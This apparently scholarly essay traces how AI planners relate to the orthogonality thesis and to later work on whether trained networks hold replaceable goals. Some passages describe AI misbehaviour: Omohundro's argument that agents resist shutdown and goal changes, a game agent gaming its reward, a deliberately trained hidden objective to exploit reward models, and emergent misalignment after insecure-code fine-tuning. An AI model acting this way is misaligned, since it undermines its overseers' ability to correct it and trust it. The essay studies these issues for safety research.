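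In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity. It may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country. Both machines could have accurate information about the world and still cause a disaster, because somebody gave them the wrong purpose.

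In his warning, Wiener treats the purpose as something a person supplies, but the programs he knew best didn't store it as a separate input. IBM's checkers program scored each possible move by weighing factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. A learning version stopped periodically to work out which weights best fitted the games it had won. Wiener reported that it could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. If its owner wanted it to lose instead, the rules of checkers would stay the same, but the program would have to learn new weights because the weights, like a planner's distance estimates, guide it toward a specific goal.

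Wiener didn't mention GPS, but he doubted that intelligent machines would carry out whatever purpose people gave them. He compared the machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient, and argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together.

In his 1983 history, Newell credited cybernetics with settling the question of whether a machine can have a purpose. He cited a 1943 paper in which Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained purpose by feedback. He held that AI later added many examples but no fundamentally different argument. Even a thermostat has a replaceable goal, since a user can turn the dial without altering the mechanism. But it has no description of the world that could serve a different kind of goal. Planners added that description, which feedback alone didn't provide.

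### Newell's knowledge level

A few years earlier, Newell had made the division between knowledge and goals in planning programs part of a general theory of intelligent agents. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, proposed a way to describe a system without mentioning its data structures or procedures. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the address in 1982.

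At this "knowledge level", an agent has a physical body that can act, knowledge and a set of goals. A goal is also knowledge of a state of affairs, but Newell kept goals structurally distinct from other knowledge because they describe what the agent is trying to bring about. Under his *principle of rationality*, if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

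An observer can use this principle to predict what the three-room robot will do without seeing its program. An observer who knows the rooms, the actions and the goal "package in A" can work out that the robot will go to C for the package. If the goal changes to "package in B", the observer can work out the robot's behaviour again from the same knowledge of the rooms and actions.

This prediction fails for the AgentSpeak robot that had a plan for "package in A" but none for "package in B". Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to an agent to predict its behaviour using the principle of rationality. By that definition, the robot didn't know how to deliver to B, even though its files contained all the relevant facts about the rooms.

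Under this definition, an agent's knowledge is available for any goal the agent has. An engineer can't use the definition as evidence that a particular program's facts will serve a new goal, because if they failed to, the observer would only attribute less knowledge to the program or treat the knowledge-level description as a poor approximation.

Newell acknowledged that the approximation is often poor. For example, someone who has just read a set of mathematical axioms doesn't know everything that follows from them. He placed the process of drawing such conclusions at the "symbol level", which covers a program's representations and procedures. GPS's table of connections and FF's distance estimates belong to this level.

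Newell also considered writing out an agent's knowledge in full, as a table covering every combination of goal, action and state. The three-room robot's table would be short, but he thought a realistic agent's would be infinite, so the agent has to intelligently generate the parts it needs. The knowledge level doesn't specify how long this takes.

Newell told his audience that his account came from the practice of AI, and his examples included the use of logic for robot tasks. He also credited game theory, econometrics and decision theory with ways to extend the principle of rationality to conflicting goals and uncertain outcomes.

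He didn't expect any extension to predict every choice. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a princess's lover must open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful woman he would have to marry. The princess knows which is which and signals him to open one, but Stockton doesn't reveal what is behind it. Even an observer who knew what she wanted and everything she knew might not be able to predict her choice.

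### Reason as a gun for hire

Herbert Simon, who developed GPS with Newell and Shaw, described human reason in similar terms. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he called reason "a gun for hire" that people can use for good or bad goals. He also called it "wholly instrumental" (quoted in Boris Smus's notes on the book). On this view, reason can help people reach their goals but not choose them.

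GPS fits this view, since it searches for ways to reach whatever target the user enters. But Simon's philosophy may have influenced GPS, rather than the other way round. He had distinguished facts from values ten years before GPS, in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), his book on decisions in organizations. There he drew on logical positivism, a philosophical movement that denied that value judgements could be true or false in the way factual statements are.

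People may be able to use reason for any goal and still do much better with some goals than with others, though the phrase "gun for hire" can also suggest that reason works equally well for all of them. In the same book, Simon contrasted an ideal decision-maker, who knows all the alternatives and maximizes expected value, with real people, who can deal with only one or a few problems at a time.

### The taxi in the textbook

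Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig taught the advantages of a replaceable goal to a much larger audience in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became a standard textbook. They compared different designs for an automated taxi.

A *reflex agent* follows rules that link what it perceives to what it does, such as braking when the car in front brakes. If it drives a taxi, its rules for when to turn work for only one destination, so a programmer has to replace them to send the taxi elsewhere. A *goal-based agent* stores the destination and works out which actions will lead there, so a passenger can redirect it by naming a new destination.

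The goal-based taxi can also update its information about the brakes when it starts to rain, and this will affect every decision that depends on them. For the reflex taxi, a programmer would have to rewrite many separate rules.

The taxi comparison makes an unusually clear case for separating knowledge from goals. Although the textbook discusses search and planning at length, a reader who remembers only the taxi may think that changing the goal is enough. The goal-based taxi must still find a new route, and its map must include the new destination. It may also need new information if the passenger asks for the quietest route instead of a new address.

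Russell and Norvig wrote that GPS implemented Aristotle's account of how people reason from an end to the means of achieving it. Later editions of their textbook also named Shakey, the robot that STRIPS controlled, as the first robot to embody a logical, goal-based agent. Their taxi example therefore has a documented connection to the planners, although they traced the idea to ancient philosophy.

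### Supergoals and drives

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) applied a similar division to an AI that might become more intelligent than people and rewrite its own program. He distinguished "supergoals", which the AI values for themselves, from subgoals, which it values only because it expects them to help achieve the supergoals. In the design he called "cleanly causal", a subgoal is simply a belief that one event leads to another. If the AI learns that an action no longer helps, it has no reason to keep valuing it.

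The BDI robot did much the same when it dropped its intention to pick up the package in C but kept the goal "package in A". GPS had used subgoals in the 1950s, but the word was common throughout AI by 2001, so Yudkowsky's use of it is only weak evidence that planners influenced his design.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a capable system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and prevent changes to its goals, unless its designers counteracted these tendencies. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't win games once it is off.

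The three-room robot can't plan to protect its goal because its world model includes rooms and a package but not the robot's own goal field. Omohundro, however, considered systems that can predict how changes to themselves would affect the outcomes they want. Such a system might resist a user's attempt to edit its goal, even if the goal is stored separately.

Omohundro based his argument on expected utility, which weights outcomes by their probability, as the robot did when it chose between the door and the corridor. He intended the argument to apply to systems of many designs, including neural networks and theorem provers. The systems he described resemble planners, but he did not need planners as a model for his argument.

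### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) stated the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, writing that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By this he meant that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

"Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. Each point on Bostrom's graph represents a possible agent with some level of intelligence and some final goal. An agent might be extremely intelligent and want only to count grains of sand. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so an agent can count as intelligent even if its goal is neither wise nor moral.

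Just before introducing the axes, Bostrom wrote that an intelligent search for the best plans and policies can take place "in the service of any goal". This is the closest the paper comes to describing a planner, where a user can change G without changing the search procedure, actions or starting state. But Bostrom's claim is about which agents are possible, while an engineer who changes G wants to know whether an existing program can pursue a different goal.

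Bostrom qualified the orthogonality thesis in several ways. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. An agent's goals may need to be integrated with the way it makes decisions before they count as its goals. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He added that the thesis doesn't imply that people could easily give a superintelligent agent the goal they want.

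Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't require an agent to store its knowledge and goals separately, as a BDI agent does. He allowed for an intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires. He compared the thesis with Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action, but argued that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. For instance, an agent's desires might be strong enough to override any motivation from its beliefs.

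Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known formulation, but the idea was older. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, which later defended a narrower version, credited Bostrom with having "formalised" it. Bostrom included the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), with little change according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014).

Yudkowsky's online reference article *Orthogonality Thesis* explained the idea with a thought experiment in which aliens offer a person a large reward for every paperclip. The person will want to know how many paperclips a course of action would produce and how to find one that produces a lot. Yudkowsky argued that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask and answer the same questions.

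A planner does something similar when it predicts the results of actions and searches for a sequence that satisfies the goal. But Yudkowsky's roughly chronological list of arguments for the thesis includes Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" but does not mention AI planners. He also did not claim that every design can accept every goal. His example was AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can pursue only goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to give it the goal of creating large diamonds in the outside world.

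### Learning the goal instead of receiving it

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell criticized the approach his textbook had helped to spread. He described a "standard model" in which people give a machine a fixed objective and judge the machine by how well it achieves that objective. He found the same model in control theory, operations research, statistics and economics.

Russell's main objection was that people can't reliably state everything they want. He compared them to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food. Russell also cited Wiener's warning about the purpose put into a machine. The citation directly links the two critics, but their examples also cover machines that aren't planners.

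Russell proposed that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain about what they are and learn about them from people's behaviour. Suppose the three-room robot initially assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user wanting the package in A and 0.3 to the user wanting it in B. It then sees the user clearing a shelf in B, which the user would do with probability 0.9 if they wanted the package there and 0.2 if they wanted it in A.

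To update its beliefs, the robot compares 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for B with 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for A. The new probability of B is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. The robot now has a reason to take the package to B, or to ask first, although nobody has typed in a new goal.

In this design, what the user wants becomes part of the robot's knowledge. The robot still has a final goal, to satisfy the user's preferences, but it can now be right or wrong about whether the user wants the package in B. Russell was therefore objecting to fixed objectives that the machine takes as certain, not to every separation of knowledge from goals. His design also makes the original separation less useful for redirecting the machine, because the user has to change its beliefs about their preferences instead of editing a goal field.

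### How much did planners influence the thesis?

The documented connections to earlier AI programs vary considerably:

| Text | Connection to earlier AI programs | Evidence that planners influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Game-playing programs | Resemblance only |
| Newell | AI practice, including robot tasks | Explicit credit |
| Simon | Author's own work on GPS | Resemblance, with an older source |
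| Russell and Norvig | GPS and Shakey | Explicit credit |
| Yudkowsky (2001) | The term "subgoal" | Shared vocabulary |
| Omohundro | AI systems of many designs | Resemblance only |
| Bostrom | "Planning" and "means-ends reasoning" | Shared vocabulary |
| Russell (2019) | The model his own textbook taught | Explicit connection through the textbook |

The claim that planners shaped the intuitions behind the orthogonality thesis rests on inference. The most plausible route is through Russell and Norvig's textbook, which credits GPS and which Bostrom knew. But the notes to *The Superintelligent Will* cite the textbook only on how to calculate the value of information, and the references include no work on planners and nothing by Newell or Simon. The only early AI program Bostrom mentions there is ELIZA, a conversation program, which he gives as an example of a simple system that people mistake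 for an intelligent one.

Similar wording doesn't settle the matter either. Newell's phrase about using knowledge "in the service of goals" is close to Bostrom's, but both are ordinary English. Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that reason can only "serve and obey" the passions, and *Instrumental Rationality and the Human Dimensions* traces the idea that rationality means finding the best means to any end to Hobbes and Hume. Decision theory is another possible source, because it separates an agent's probabilities from the values the agent assigns to outcomes.

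These older ideas could have influenced both the planners and writing about AI risk. Laird and Rosenbloom report that Newell worked on game theory with Oskar Morgenstern at Princeton before he turned to AI. Morgenstern and John von Neumann had developed the theory of expected utility that Omohundro later used. Planners were a working example of these ideas and probably made them easier to imagine in a machine, but the published evidence doesn't establish that Bostrom or the other writers on AI risk got them from planners.

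## Does the argument from planners to any goal succeed?

Whether or not Bostrom took the orthogonality thesis from planners, they may still be evidence for it. The argument from planners to the thesis has five steps:

1. A planner can answer the question "Which actions would bring about G?" for many different goals G, using the same world model.
2. A system that keeps asking this question about G, and acts on the answers, is an agent that pursues G.
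3. Answering the question doesn't require the system, or anyone else, to think G worth having.
4. A far more capable system could answer the question for far harder problems, and still for very different goals.
5. Highly capable agents with very different goals are therefore possible.

The planners described so far support the first three steps well, as long as "many" isn't replaced with "all". If the package contains medicine, the three-room robot can plan to carry it away from a patient as easily as to deliver it. The fourth step goes beyond this evidence, because GPS and STRIPS handled small problems that people had prepared for them, and their record can't establish what a highly capable system would be like.

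### Attaching a goal to an adviser

Armstrong tried to justify the leap with an imaginary Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers people's questions about the world, including what would happen if they made a particular decision. Suppose someone connects the Oracle to an AI that has ordinary human ability and goal G. The AI queries the Oracle about the outcome of each of its options and chooses the one that best achieves G. Together, the two systems form a superintelligent agent with goal G.

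This is the planner argument on a larger scale. Anyone who rejects it must hold that an Oracle is impossible, or that a system's skill at predicting and choosing would disappear if somebody gave it a different goal. But if the human-level half of the pair has to think of the options, the pair may miss plans that no human would propose. To avoid this, the Oracle must suggest actions as well as judge them, which already makes it most of a planner.

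Armstrong also made a theoretical argument. He imagined an agent with the powers of AIXI, an ideal version of AIXI-tl that no computer could run, trying to design a practical machine to pursue the agent's goal. A critic who denies that such a machine can exist would have to accept that a whole society, strongly motivated and given a million years, would also fail to build one.

Like Bostrom, he made exceptions for goals too complicated for the agent to handle and for goals about its own intelligence. He also conceded that his arguments don't prove the thesis for agents that people could really build, although he thought they made it more likely.

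Armstrong considered two rival views about superintelligences that people design. Under *convergence*, they would all end up with one of a small set of goals. Under *incompleteness*, large categories of goals would be out of reach. Armstrong found convergence very unlikely, because it would have to happen even if designers foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it. He admitted that the same reasoning is weaker against incompleteness. Planners are also weaker evidence against incompleteness, since they handle many goals but cannot handle certain kinds.

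### As tractable as their goals

Yudkowsky's condition that goal-directed agents are "as tractable as their goals" deals with some of those gaps. If nobody could work out how to achieve something even for an enormous payment, the thesis doesn't require an agent that achieves it. His examples include a goal about a cryptographic code computed from the state of the whole universe, and the contradictory goal of having both an even and an odd number of apples. In the three-room world, the goal "package in A and in the robot's grip" is contradictory in the same way.

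The condition also covers Bylander's hard single-fact goals. A person seeking the reward for reaching one would have as much trouble as a planner, so the difficulty comes from the problem and isn't evidence against the possibility of an agent with that goal.

Yudkowsky distinguished a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no special defect or complication, such as being unable to notice that its goal is pointless. He accepted that it would count against the strong form if agents with certain goals had special trouble keeping those goals, or building successors that shared them, even if the goals were easy to achieve.

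Classical planners can't support that part of the argument, because they don't model themselves. They show only that finding actions in the outside world need not depend on how appealing the goal is.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had doubts of this kind. According to Yudkowsky's article, he saw a significant chance, though not the most likely case, that only some tractable goals could remain stable in powerful systems. Goals about a system's own sensory data might remain stable where human-friendly goals would not, because the sensory goals are easier for trainers to check. The thesis would then be false in a way that makes AI more dangerous. In the comments, Christiano called 99 per cent confidence in the thesis far too high.

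Another objection is that the same reasoning proves too much. The space of possible minds is vast, so it presumably includes some that believe 2 + 2 = 5, but nobody would expect them to be good engineers. Yudkowsky granted that this makes the sheer number of possible minds a weak argument. His better argument is that preferences and predictions can vary separately. False arithmetic would spoil an agent's predictions, but a preference for paperclips would not. Planners are useful evidence for this point because changing G from "package in A" to "package in B" does not change what the model predicts the robot's next move will do.

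### Three conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from the argument, and each one needs different support:

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Capable agents with very different goals can exist | All five steps, but no separate place for the goal |
| A user can replace one system's goal cheaply | A goal stored where the user can change it, knowledge that covers the new goal, and guidance that is cheap to recompute |
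| The systems people actually train have a replaceable goal | Evidence that training produces something that works as a goal, and that changing it leaves the system's abilities intact |

Someone could accept that agents with very different goals can exist and reject the other two conclusions. For example, a firm could build a separate machine for each goal, with the goal spread through that machine's wiring. Conversely, a satnav's destination is easy to replace, but that is hardly relevant to superintelligence.

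In an earlier draft of his paper, Armstrong argued that the orthogonality thesis is easy to demonstrate for an agent whose utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) is separate from the part that calculates what to do, because one can simply replace the function. He added that neural networks, evolved programs and humans aren't built like this, and spent most of the paper on these harder cases.

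### Minds without goal statements

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that alarming predictions about AI depend on a particular kind of design, which he called "Canonical Logical AI". A system of this kind represents both the world and its own goals as logical statements. It has machinery for breaking goals into subgoals and a function that scores possible states. Loosemore traced this machinery back to Newell and Simon's means-ends analysis.

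Loosemore's alternative was a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many simple elements adjust to one another to satisfy weak constraints. Motivation, like thought, would be spread through the system, which would then depend less on a single goal statement that a programmer could get wrong. Comparing the two designs, he pointed out that nobody had built a logical AI with general abilities near the human level, whereas he counted the world's roughly seven billion people as swarm systems.

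He also thought the frightening examples were incoherent. In one, an AI told to make people happy puts them all on a dopamine drip. A superintelligent system would know that its reasoning can go wrong, yet if its programmers told it that the drip was such an error, it would have to reply that it didn't care.

Loosemore's comparison is a good reason not to assume that what is true of planners is true of all minds, and the general-purpose systems developed since then have been neural networks, not logical planners. But his seven billion human examples support the first conclusion, because people have no goal field and their goals still differ widely. Armstrong's list includes saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists.

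The reply to the dopamine example depends on what the system is wrong about. Suppose a user types "package in A" but means B. Even if the robot has excellent evidence that the user meant B, its six-step plan is still correct for A. The robot will change course only if somebody built it to act on what the user meant. A designer can add code that checks with the user, but people can make mistakes in that code too, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a passage that Loosemore quotes.

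### Could a capable system think better of its goal?

A different challenge concerns the word "capable" in the conclusion. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal, from *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to reconsider what one is doing. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. But they object that the argument for human extinction also requires a machine with general intelligence, and they see no reason why such a machine couldn't reflect on its goals.

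Müller and Cannon imagine a successor to AlphaGo, the program that plays Go. A program that considers only the board can't threaten anyone. To be dangerous, the successor would have to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. They ask why a program that can realize this couldn't also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think it's arbitrary to assume it could do one but not the other.

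In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that being able to have a thought is different from having a motive to act on it. A system whose only final goal is to make paperclips might write excellent papers on ethics. It could consider adopting a better goal and correctly predict that this would lead to fewer paperclips, which would make the change a mistake by the only goal it has.

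This reply gives a reason for drawing the line that Müller and Cannon thought arbitrary. A system that searches for ways to win can use the claim "I can't win if someone turns me off" because it is a prediction about winning. It can use "Some things matter more than winning" only if it already has another goal.

However, people sometimes revise their deepest goals. Dung answers that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drive to breathe, which nobody reasons away, or that machines may differ from humans here. He also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, capable systems would tend to acquire some moral concern as they learned, though a system without it would still be possible.

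The reply to Müller and Cannon shows that the idea of a capable agent with a fixed goal is coherent, and a planner is a small example of one. But a planner gets its abilities from a programmer, so the argument from planners can't settle how often a system that has to learn wide-ranging abilities would end up with a fixed and peculiar goal.

### What flexibility costs

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, challenges the second conclusion, that goals are easy to replace, in *Orthogonality is expensive*. He distinguishes orthogonality in design, meaning that people can build a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning that one system can switch between goals while operating. A planner with a separate world model, search procedure and reward function has both. Many systems trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards for what it does, lack orthogonality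 at runtime.

Such a system often learns a *policy*, a rule that maps situations directly to actions, and never searches for a plan. The policy is quick to use because the planning was done during training, but like the robot's universal plan, it suits only one goal.

The world model can also become specialized. A network rewarded only for delivering packages from C to A isn't rewarded for learning what happens when it puts one down in B. Changing the goal later won't supply that knowledge, because the network never acquired it. GUIDON had a similar problem because its medical rules left out what students needed. Millidge concluded that full flexibility is one end of a trade-off, and that nobody should expect it by default or even treat it as the ideal.

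Readers replied that the orthogonality thesis concerns only which agents are possible. Millidge agreed this was a fair point and moved the distinction between design and runtime from a footnote into the main text. His argument therefore doesn't challenge the first conclusion, but it is a strong reason to doubt the second. Planners such as FF are evidence for his argument, since even they need new estimates for each goal.

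Whether general knowledge is worth keeping also depends on what a system is for. A system that must serve millions of users with different requests has reason to keep it. One commenter suggested that *foundation models*, large networks trained on very broad data, can pursue any goal that is plausible given that data. This flexibility is limited, but it covers most goals people would think to ask for.

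Dung offers trained systems as evidence for another kind of independence. Developers can train a system to maximize almost any reward, within limits (for example, the reward mustn't be too rare). Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles forever, skilfully pursuing a goal that nobody wanted. This is orthogonality in design, since developers have to retrain the system to change its goal. Dung leaves open whether training on a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to carry out complex tasks in the real world.

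### The goal slot

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope challenged the third conclusion. Their main target was the argument that a trained AI will probably have hidden goals because so many hidden goals are compatible with good behaviour in training. Some versions assume what Joe Carlsmith, in the report Belrose and Pope were answering, described as a "goal-achieving engine" with a separate "goal slot". The engine immediately starts working toward any new goal put in the slot.

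Belrose and Pope doubted that training produces anything of the kind. Partly for Millidge's reasons, they expected networks trained as a whole for a task to do better than networks assembled from reusable parts. They preferred a view they called *goal reductionism*, which holds that a network learns many habits, triggered by different situations. On this view, the habits produce the behaviour, which people may then find it convenient to sum up as a goal.

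They also argued that an explicit objective inside a system might not be its goal in any useful sense. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose plans for an operation. A second program, trained on past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the language model proposes a few ordinary plans, the hospital gets a cautious operation. If it proposes an enormous number, the system may pick one in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate.

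An administrator could replace the lawsuit program with one that estimates cost, and the hospital would get different plans. In that sense the system does have a slot. But the system's behaviour also depends on which plans the language model proposes, and the score is reliable only for plans that resemble the past cases. In PDDL, by contrast, "package in A" has the same meaning however many plans the planner considers.

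One reply to the attack on goal slots is that the first conclusion doesn't depend on a slot, since an agent made entirely of habits could still reliably bring about a strange result. Another is that even if goals are patterns in behaviour, something inside the system may still control those patterns. Belrose later explained that the attack was a fallback, which readers could ignore if they already rejected the counting argument. Whether trained networks contain anything like a goal slot is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to examine the networks' internals.

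### Looking for goals inside networks

A reader's comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cites an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, and the network learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Placing the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to correct this.

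Both versions of the network would have looked equally good on the original levels. Nobody had typed in "go right", so nobody could correct it by editing a field. The trainers had to change the examples and retrain the network. That took little effort in this case, but it is closer to rewriting a reflex agent than to giving a planner a new goal.

A related experiment came closer to finding a slot. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues studied a network trained to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

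The researchers examined a layer in the middle of the network. This layer had 128 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. Eleven of the channels tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers could often send the mouse toward a square of their choice by overwriting numbers in these eleven channels while the network was running, without retraining it.

Their control was only partial. The network kept several copies of the information, and the corner continued to attract the mouse. The channels also accept only one kind of goal, a place to go, with no obvious way to specify a route that visits every square. Still, the result counts against a strict version of goal reductionism, because a small edit inside the network redirected behaviour across much of the maze.

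Sokoban is a harder test because the player has to push boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no planner built in. They trained simple detectors on the network's internal activity. For each square of the eight-by-eight board, the detectors could predict whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction.

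To check that the network used this information, the researchers added the pattern for a different route to its activity, and the network tended to take that route. A network can therefore learn to plan without anyone giving it a separate search procedure. But the researchers changed the plan, not the final goal of getting the boxes onto the marked squares, and they didn't find a place where someone could change that goal.

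### Prompts and dispositions

Anyone can give a language model a new goal in a sentence. A user can ask it to summarize a contract and then to find the contract's weakest clause. Like a planner's goal, the *prompt*, the text that the user enters, is an input that doesn't change the system's stored knowledge. Language models therefore seem at first to settle the question.

A prompt can do this only because of how the model was trained. Training gives the model *dispositions*, which are lasting tendencies, such as following instructions, refusing some requests or flattering the user, that affect how it responds to every prompt. A new prompt changes the task but not these dispositions, just as pressing a button in a lift changes its destination but not how it responds to buttons. The ease of replacing a model's task is therefore good evidence that its knowledge can serve many requests, but poor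 evidence that its dispositions are easy to replace.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a language model to have a particular disposition. Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, a program that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained the model on documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited errors that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit.

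This resembles a planner in one respect, because the model combined a general aim, pleasing reward models, with separate information about what pleases them, so new information led to new behaviour. Four teams who didn't know about the hidden aim then investigated the model, and three discovered it using the model's training data, prompts designed to make the model reveal it, and tools for interpreting the model's internal activity. People can therefore sometimes detect a trained aim, at least one that somebody deliberately put there, but this result doesn't show that they can replace it.

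Jan Betley and colleagues found that changing a disposition can have unexpected effects. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none.

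The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the code was the same. The model had apparently learned something about what sort of assistant writes such code. Changing its behaviour took only six thousand examples, very little compared with its original training, but the change went beyond the behaviour in those examples. Someone who retrains a language model therefore has to test what else has changed, whereas an engineer who edits the goal line in a PDDL file knows that the actions are the same as before.
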